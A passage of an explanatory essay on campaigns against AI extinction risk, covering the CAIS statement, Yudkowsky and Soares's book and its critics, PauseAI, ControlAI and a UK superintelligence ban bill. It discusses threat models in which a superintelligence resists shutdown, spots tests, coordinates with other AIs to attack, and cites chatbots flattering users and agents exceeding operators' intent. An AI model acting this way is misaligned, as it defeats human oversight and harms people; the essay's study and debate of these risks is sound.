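Politicians took up the sentence quickly. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) said that the statement had put extinction "firmly within the Overton window" and had "significantly affected the thinking" of leaders in the United States and Britain. The Center was describing its own success in a newsletter that also asked for donations. The evidence is stronger for some countries than for others, and it is thin for the United States. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the statement, she answered that the country must first mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

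António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters on 12 June that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat to human existence comparable with nuclear war. He did not name the statement, but *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) connected the two, and no other statement seems to fit. His version was stronger than the original and close to CAIS's headline. He then warned that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing, and spent most of his remarks on hate and lies online (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*).

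Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in full in her annual address that September, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023). She also proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and urged legislators to adopt the AI Act soon, though work on that law had begun before the statement appeared.

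The sentence's clearest link to government policy is in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded within days that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the whole sentence and said that leaders must take such risks seriously "when so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of them. This was the effect CAIS had hoped the executives' signatures would have. Yet he also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk at present, and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and an international expert panel. These measures were enough to meet the sentence's demand, since a government can make a risk a priority by studying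 it.

At Bletchley, governments agreed on weaker language. Their declaration recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government, and mentions unintended problems in controlling advanced AI. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the declaration does not mention extinction. CAIS says it was one of the main technical advisers on the summit's science track, which would be a more direct route to influence than the statement. Neither Sunak's speech nor the declaration shows that the summit depended on the statement.

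### What CAIS backs in 2026

CAIS still hosts the sentence, now under the more pointed title *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Some of its signatories have since wanted more. Krueger, whose idea led to the 2023 sentence, wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger 2026) in January 2026, whereas the sentence had called for a priority "alongside" other risks. Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song support *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July request that the US government help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development.

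CAIS is now helping a campaign that makes an explicit demand. Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, is fronted by YouTube creators such as Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Its signatories warn that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign says it plans for CAIS to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026, but does not report a delivery.

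The organisers add some detail outside the text that people sign. They want governments to track the specialised chips that AI companies need, and to restrict how and when developers build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would slow down together, and an international watchdog would check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The organisers explain who should act and how the demands would be enforced far more clearly than CAIS did in 2023, but they don't specify how fast development could proceed or when the slowdown would end.

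A slowdown is weaker than a prohibition, since a company could still build superintelligence under it, only later. But the organisers blur the difference by also joining, under the heading "The Plan", FLI's October 2025 call for a conditional prohibition. When FLI published that call, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it as a demand for a "superintelligence moratorium". Someone who signs the petition endorses only the slowdown, and may have other concerns in mind. Lindsay Nikole, one of the creators, said she signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation.

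## Yudkowsky, Soares and the argument for a complete ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March 2023, he called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI, the nonprofit he co-founded, soon adopted the same aim, and in September 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published a book arguing for such a halt.

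### The article in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than none, and that he respected the people who had signed. But FLI had written about "human-competitive" systems, and he was worried about what happens after AI passes the human level. He argued that nobody can calculate the critical thresholds in advance, so a lab might cross one without noticing. He thought the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Getting from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, which would be about 60 times the length of FLI's pause.

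Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI, with no exceptions for themselves or their armies. Governments would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use for a training run. The cap would fall over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. He would have liked to exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but he was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters at all.

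FLI had said almost nothing about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the countries inside it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was what it took to stop large training runs.

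Some critics accused Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes, and others accused him of calling for violence. He answered both within two days. He said he had meant that countries should destroy a rogue data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and that he still supported the taboo against using such weapons first. The article does not propose a nuclear attack. On violence, he replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that honest writers admit this, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force.

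Yudkowsky had more trouble with the objection that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, which makes it hard to describe bombing a non-signatory as enforcing a treaty. He conceded that such a strike would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. That precedent is weak for his hardest case, a strike on a nuclear-armed country, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

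Whether the policy makes sense depends heavily on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone almost certain that unrestrained development will kill everyone should accept a considerable risk of nuclear war to stop it, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But someone who puts the chance at 10% has to weigh how far the policy would lower that figure against how far it would raise the risk of war, and could reasonably conclude that it would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the policy, and wrote that he expected "that we all die".

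The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing. The article may also have cost the field money. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled talking to someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was a large part of the reason.

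### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky rejected this assumption when he first looked into the alignment problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to solving that problem. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research effort, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", and MIRI started to scale the work back. The low point, which Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, was a post of 1 April 2022 that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

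In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said it would now give priority to winning an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and to the public communication this required. Research would continue but would probably come third. He said MIRI had changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the idea of extinction more seriously than it had expected. He was encouraged by the CAIS statement and by a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. He still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

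Lisa Thiergart, one of his colleagues, dissented in a footnote. She thought that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical arguments made to regulators and lab leaders would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical ones made to the public. A reader of the post questioned its pessimism. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and said that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein found that they did not need it. The objection is fair, but it is less reassuring about timing, since most MIRI researchers expected AGI in under ten years.

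That May, MIRI said its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with experience in national security. It also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians follow their voters, and technical readers, because they would hold its arguments to a high standard. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to.

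MIRI's communications manager wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, but that she wanted to "shatter it". She said staff at other organisations often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so somebody had to give the full message. MIRI left it to others to organise protests and build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous and hoped to find another spokesperson, but the strategy's most prominent product was a book he co-wrote.

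As a more modest step, MIRI also asked governments that would not yet halt development to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal powers and technical controls they would need to halt it later. By December 2024 MIRI had reserves of $16 million, enough for about two years, but it did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund political work (MIRI, 2024).

### The argument of the book

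*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI will eventually surpass people at everything, as it did at chess and Go, though they do not say when. They then argue from four premises to the conclusion in the title.

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them. Nobody knows how to read a goal off a trained system's numbers or write one into them.
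2. Training does not fix what a system will want, and the goals that emerge are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would prevail. It would have uses for the resources people live on, and reasons to stop them from switching it off.
4. There is no second try. If the first system able to overpower humanity has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct them.

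Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, because even a conscientious company has no way to give the system a chosen goal. They limit the claim to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present-day understanding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, accepts nearly all of the argument but would say only that everyone "probably" dies. Most of the serious criticism concerns whether the argument can support a claim stronger than "probably".

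Few reviewers deny that AI systems are grown rather than hand-written. In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier argues that this may be good news, because developers grow the systems on human writing, which is full of human values. The misbehaviour so far has also had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. The book's example of strangeness is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, but Collier thought it behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Developers have also largely trained such hostility away. She adds that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he still assumed that programmers would write it by hand, so she doubts that his conclusion has much to do with how developers now build AI.

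Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replies that getting a model to behave politely is a much weaker achievement than aligning it. He says developers suppress bad behaviour without understanding its cause, and that it can return as soon as users switch to Portuguese. Collier agrees that methods which worked on a 2023 chatbot may fail on far more capable systems. But she reasonably objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use the faults of present systems as evidence and leave out the repairs.

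Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it left them wanting things that used to help with that, such as sweet food and sex. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose and contraception. The misplaced coin experiment described earlier shows a similar failure in an AI system, but *IABIED Book Review* points out that the book seems to leave it out. The review adds that training may even favour the wrong goal if that goal is simpler than the intended one.

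MacAskill thinks evolution is a poor guide to how hard alignment is, because developers are deliberately trying to build systems that keep their intended goals in new situations, whereas nothing directed evolution to produce creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in new surroundings. Developers also have better tools. They can correct a system in detail, inspect some of what happens inside it, train away any general tendency to seek power, and test it in thousands of situations, including ones designed to make it fail.

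Bensinger grants that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks them very unlikely to suffice if companies race to build superintelligence. He says the analogy illustrates that the link between training and eventual goals is complicated, and warns that fixes that look convincing can fail under pressure. The book adds that some complications will stay hidden until late, for instance until a system has had a long time to reflect or has built other AI systems. Nobody can stage the decisive situation either, because a system that could take over cannot be tested safely, and a capable one might recognize a simulation. This is a good reason to limit trust in test results, but it does not show that success is "vanishingly unlikely". *IABIED Book Review* defends such confidence by comparing it to knowing that one's lottery ticket will lose. The comparison works if human-compatible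 goals are a tiny share of the goals that training might produce, and Collier's point about human writing is a reason to doubt that they are.

The third premise is less controversial among people who work on AI safety. Collier reports that they widely agree a superintelligence could dominate the world and would be inclined to, but agree less that people would die out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. They also consider whether an AI might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, and Collier finds some of their answers convincing.

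She objects more strongly to the assumption that a single AI will dominate and that other systems will be unable to monitor or counter it. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for several AIs, and in one passage they imagine thousands of superhuman systems, all waiting until an attack would succeed. Numbers alone would not help people much, since rival AIs would protect humanity only if some of them wanted to, which again depends on the second premise. MacAskill has suggested that even a misaligned AI might prefer a deal with humans to a risky takeover attempt, if it was risk-averse and kept its promises. He considered the possibility that such deals might be impossible, and answered that people should then make sure they are possible. Bensinger thought the more natural response would be not to build the AI.

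The longest dispute is about the fourth premise. Collier argues that it assumes a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. In her view, progress has been fast but fairly predictable. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range. If progress is continuous, she writes, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

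Max Harms of MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's usual abbreviation online), answers that the book's disaster story involves AI systems that cannot improve themselves much before they defeat humanity. He compares the problem to an asteroid detected so late that engineers can use everything they know about spacecraft but have time for only one attempt to deflect it. He argues that people might learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would gain no experience with a system strong enough to succeed. In a comment on Harms's piece, Collier conceded that she had described Yudkowsky and Soares's view of takeoff too strongly, but maintained that their story makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

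Harms is right about the number of tries, more or less by definition, since the first system able to overpower everyone is the first whose failure is irreversible. But how likely that try is to succeed depends on how much people can learn beforehand. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by Buck Shlegeris, contains the most exact account of this gap in the argument. Shlegeris, a safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's methods in today's world. But it may arrive decades from now, after people have lived with powerful AI for years and grown used to it doing harmful things that nobody intended. To get from the careful version of the thesis to the blunt one in the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that none of this would change the outcome, and Shlegeris found almost nothing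 about that in the book.

MacAskill proposes one way gradual progress could change the outcome. People would align or control a system slightly below their own level, use its help with the next one, and so on. Bensinger thinks this requires too many things to go right, including steady progress, enough time and careful companies. He notes that Paul Christiano, probably the most influential advocate of the gradual view, gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. Christiano later said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost the bet. Bensinger doubts that anyone can be more than 90% sure of every step in MacAskill's plan. He concludes that it has at least a one-in-ten chance of ending in ruin, and says nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds.

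MacAskill replied that the book does not claim a "10% chance of ruin". He has put the risk from AI at 1% to 10%. Zach Robinson, a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, cited 2022 estimates by skilled forecasters and AI researchers that put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% to 3%. He also mentioned research that found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term forecasts, which undermines the low and high estimates equally.

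The critics dispute only part of the argument. Shlegeris would readily endorse a weaker book arguing that survival is uncertain, that society should require developers to show an extremely low probability of extinction, and that they are not on course to do so. That argument would still put the burden of proof on developers, as FLI did in 2023, but it would not by itself show that a worldwide ban is the only remedy.

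### Why everyone, and why eight chips

If the four premises hold, a ban must cover everyone to work. Chinese companies could finish the work if only American ones stopped, and militaries could still do so if every company stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares also think nobody knows how close developers can safely get to superintelligence. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that a complete ban "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", possibly for decades.

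In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They mean Nvidia's H100, which cost around $30,000 in 2025, so the rule would first affect people who had spent about $270,000 on chips. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of such chips or more. They admit that the number is a cautious guess. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* argues that setting the limit too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. Their online draft treaty doubles the limit to 16.

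They think governments could enforce such a limit because the hardware is hard to hide. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip uses about as much electricity as an American home, so a leading data centre uses as much as a small city. Satellites can also see the data centre. A government might hide one inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but 200,000 chips would need about 20 tanker lorries of fuel a day.

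Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research that makes AI more capable, including its publication. Every improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed for a dangerous system, so a limit on hardware alone would become less effective over time. Research is harder to police than hardware, but they estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the necessary skills. They suggest that governments could pay these people to work on something else, as the United States did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. They concede that their plan depends on acting soon.

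Yudkowsky and Soares ask for less strict limits than Yudkowsky did in 2023. People could keep using ChatGPT and similar tools, and developers could keep building medical AI under supervision, as long as it stayed narrow. Their position on the use of force is closer to his earlier one, since their draft treaty still provides for "Protective Actions" against dangerous projects.

In principle, the ban would be temporary. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and MIRI has said it would be an enormous tragedy if that never happened. They think people should first make themselves more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter successors. Their demand is therefore a conditional prohibition, though few voters would recognise the condition as one. Arc magazine's reviewer noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares play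 down this condition in their book, apparently to keep their coalition broad.

Collier wrote that mainstream safety organisations regard the chip limit as impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. The economic charge is exaggerated. As Harms replied, hardly anyone keeps nine H100s at home, and an economy that goes on using its existing AI does not get poorer. But it would give up whatever growth the next generation of AI would have brought, which could be large.

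MacAskill's objections are more serious. He thinks a global ban is extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could do harm by halting the leaders while laggards catch up, leaving more competitors in the race when it resumed. Pursuing a ban might also distract people from easier measures or convince them that the situation is hopeless. The objection about laggards applies only to a halt that fails to bind them, and Yudkowsky and Soares want one that binds everybody. The objection that a ban is unlikely is harder to answer, and Yudkowsky said much the same in 2023. MacAskill and Shlegeris favour many partial measures that each lower the risk a little, while MIRI doubts that any number of them would lower it enough.

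MacAskill is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on what governments should do now. He wrote that he supports monitoring computing power, and that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development". Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same request, as a minimum, of readers who do not accept an immediate halt. Bensinger thought agreement on such policies mattered far more than whether the risk was nearer 20% or 100%.

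### Sales, reviews and changed minds

The book reached number eight among nonfiction titles on Apple Books and number two in Britain, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also entered the New York Times bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025, and The New Yorker included it among the best books of the year so far.

Critics disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", and Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but had made no scientific case, and Gary Marcus advised readers of The Times Literary Supplement to treat the book with great skepticism. In The Spectator, Paul Wood called it important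 in September, but a month later the magazine's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed it as "third-rate sci-fi" with poor technical and geopolitical analysis.

Some people who reject the thesis recommend the book anyway. Shlegeris knew of nothing half as good at explaining the basic danger to a general reader, though he suggested skipping the last part, on what should be done. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. Collier declined to recommend it. She argued that the details matter because different accounts of how AI might take over imply different policies, and she pointed newcomers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead.

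There is little evidence that the book changed anyone's position. Steven Levy of Wired thought its scenarios too bizarre to be true, though he could not be sure they were wrong, and he found its remedies even less plausible than the catastrophe. Shlegeris was not persuaded. Harms says the book showed him that the case does not depend on an intelligence explosion, but he already worked for MIRI. MacAskill did not change his mind either, but the argument over his review led him to say publicly how much he favoured being able to slow AI down, which was easy to miss in the review.

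## Campaigns that took the demand to lawmakers

MIRI wrote for policymakers and did not organise protests. PauseAI and ControlAI, which both began in 2023, campaign more directly. PauseAI holds demonstrations, and ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time. By September 2026 lawmakers in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though ControlAI had won its support in Parliament for a much milder text.

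### PauseAI's protests and its conditions

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, became worried about AI after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In May 2023 he put his job running a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Five people came to its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Members protested at the Bletchley summit that November, and in February 2024 they gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because OpenAI had dropped a rule against military use of its models. On 13 May 2024, shortly before a second AI summit in Seoul, they held protests in thirteen countries.

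PauseAI wants governments to set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under its proposal, developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee their safety, and could release them only after tests had found no dangerous capabilities. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal. Training could resume once there was proof and a strong scientific consensus that researchers had solved the alignment problem. PauseAI accepts that the problem may have no solution, in which case training would never resume.

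The "temporary pause" in PauseAI's stated goal was a conditional prohibition from the start. The organisation is now more open about this, and its home page, *Don't let AI companies gamble with our future*, opens with FLI's October 2025 call for a prohibition. PauseAI's policy needed little change to accommodate that call.

Meindertsma called the Bletchley declaration a small first step and said the world needed binding treaties. He cited the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. The laser ban is the closer parallel because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had made much use of such weapons. But unlike AI, blinding lasers had not attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

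PauseAI has also made small requests. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of its safety testing. They wanted the company to keep the pledge.

### ControlAI's plan and its briefings

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a London nonprofit. In October 2024 he and three co-writers published its three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*. In the first phase, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban its development, as well as AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment their developers put them in. They would also require licenses to train powerful general models. In the second phase, countries would build international institutions strong enough to keep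 the ban in place. In the third, they would work out how to build advanced AI that stays under human control.

Twenty years is a more definite period than FLI gave in 2023, and shorter than the delay of at least 30 years that Yudkowsky thought might be necessary. The bans on particular abilities matter more for what came later, because ControlAI's lawyers could turn them into offences.

ControlAI's method is simple and laborious. Its staff write to legislators, often with no introduction, and ask for a meeting. They explain the risk of extinction and then ask the legislator to support a short public statement. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser there, reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians since late 2024. About a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.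 She found that very few of them were up to date on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians supported the statement, and by July 2026 more than 125 did, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

This is a lot of supporters for a small organisation, but it is less than a tenth of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses of the UK Parliament. Many of the supporters are peers, who do not answer to voters and have limited power over legislation.

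### What the parliamentarians signed

The supporters' statement begins with the CAIS sentence of May 2023, then praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and growth. It says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", yet the signatories ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems rather than a ban. The Labour Party had already promised such regulation in its 2024 election manifesto.

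A law requiring developers to publish their test results would satisfy that request, as would a licensing scheme or a full prohibition. Like the CAIS sentence, the text can therefore be read in several ways, though it is more specific because it names a government and a type of measure. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the British bill, described the coalition accurately when he wrote that its members recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", without saying that they support a ban.

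Some campaigners want much less than ControlAI does. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and has led the campaign there, told Ahmed that success to her would mean large investment in British AI and formal government recognition of superintelligence as a threat "with guardrails put in place". She also complained that Britain was being left behind in AI development. Her definition of success did not include a prohibition on superintelligence, though a person could want both that and more British AI.

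Others want everything ControlAI wants. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, signed FLI's call for a prohibition in 2025. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he argued that Britain should ban the technology at home and then recruit other states. He called prohibition a "sure-shot way" of keeping humanity in control, though his appeal to other states implies that a British ban alone would not be enough. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), another peer asked ministers for a domestic ban, an international ban, and a public admission that superintelligence threatens extinction.

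A better measure of support for a ban came in September 2026, when ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Even if all of them had also supported the earlier statement, which isn't certain, roughly two in five of its supporters had not asked for a ban, though some may not have got round to it. Still, 70 is far more than a sceptic would have predicted from the earlier text, and suggests that the mild statement was a first step for many people.

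### Modest rules or a plain demand

People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to tell politicians everything they want. One side prefers to ask for rules that can pass. It argues that a legislature can strengthen a weak rule later, and will by then have officials who understand the subject, while a failed ban may convince politicians that only cranks care about the issue. Its best example is California, where the governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, then signed a narrower one in September 2025. That law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

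The other side replies that none of this stops anyone from training AI systems. ControlAI and MIRI also argue that legislators are guided by what experts ask for. If experts privately want a ban but publicly request reporting rules, a reasonable minister will conclude that reporting rules are enough. Supporters recruited with a mild text may also withdraw when they see the real demand.

ControlAI has used both approaches. While campaigning for a ban, it also promoted the narrower measure in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel backed. A kill switch is an emergency power to shut down AI systems, and a government could have one without banning anyone from building such systems. ControlAI was pleased that the amendment might put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

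The case for the plain demand often rests on the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable. Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan in the 1990s, argued that politicians mostly stay inside this range, so campaigners should try to shift it and let the politicians follow. A related idea is the radical flank effect, the influence that a movement's most extreme members have on how people treat its moderates. A group demanding a total ban can make a group demanding audits look sensible, or it can lead the public to dismiss the whole movement as unreasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who introduced the term in the 1980s, found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s, though other events of that decade may also have contributed to the increase.

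Two online experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022 give cleaner evidence. One was about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more.

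Radical tactics produced this effect and radical aims did not, so the finding does not support asking for more, although campaigners sometimes cite it that way. ControlAI has a radical aim but uses very respectable tactics, meetings and letters. PauseAI's tactics are only slightly more radical. Its protests are lawful, unlike those of Stop AI, a smaller American group whose members have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. On this evidence, demanding a ban politely should do little to help the moderates, and there is no sign that it hurts them.

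A field study found similar evidence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Here too, the radicals used disruptive tactics. The study also had no comparison group that had not been exposed to the protest, since everyone in Britain could hear about it.

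The closest experiments on AI tested alarming messages rather than demands. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. This offers some reassurance to those who feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would crowd out other concerns.

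All these participants were members of the public. A legislator asked for a ban has to consider party whips, the Treasury and the American reaction, and nobody has run an experiment on how those pressures affect the response.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI had written the bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

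The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the British state. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to subvert the government, the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services, or make them ineffective. This spares a court from having to compare a machine with the human mind. But nobody can safely wait for a system to demonstrate that it meets the definition, so ControlAI also restricts three kinds of precursor:

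- Resources, above all computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much and for what purpose.
- Skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, whenever a system can do these without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
- Accelerants, which at first would mean automated AI research. Doing it intentionally would be a crime in itself.

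Anyone who developed superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the destruction of its models. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems there. Ministers could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. They would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

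Restricting the precursors solves the timing problem, but it could also affect legitimate security work. Under the draft, work designed to make a model materially better at hacking counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A British security firm that improved an AI tool for finding weaknesses in its clients' networks might have to persuade a court that it was not committing a crime punishable by life imprisonment. The draft also has no clause for lifting the ban, so it would last until Parliament repealed it, whereas FLI's prohibition would end once there was scientific consensus and public support.

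The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not consider the bill the "right approach", but that ministers were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Radical flank theory would predict that a government would reject the larger demand while becoming more open to a smaller one. But there are other explanations. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, had already told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The day before Sobel's speech, Narayan also told MPs about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Those incidents could have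 influenced ministers even without the campaign.

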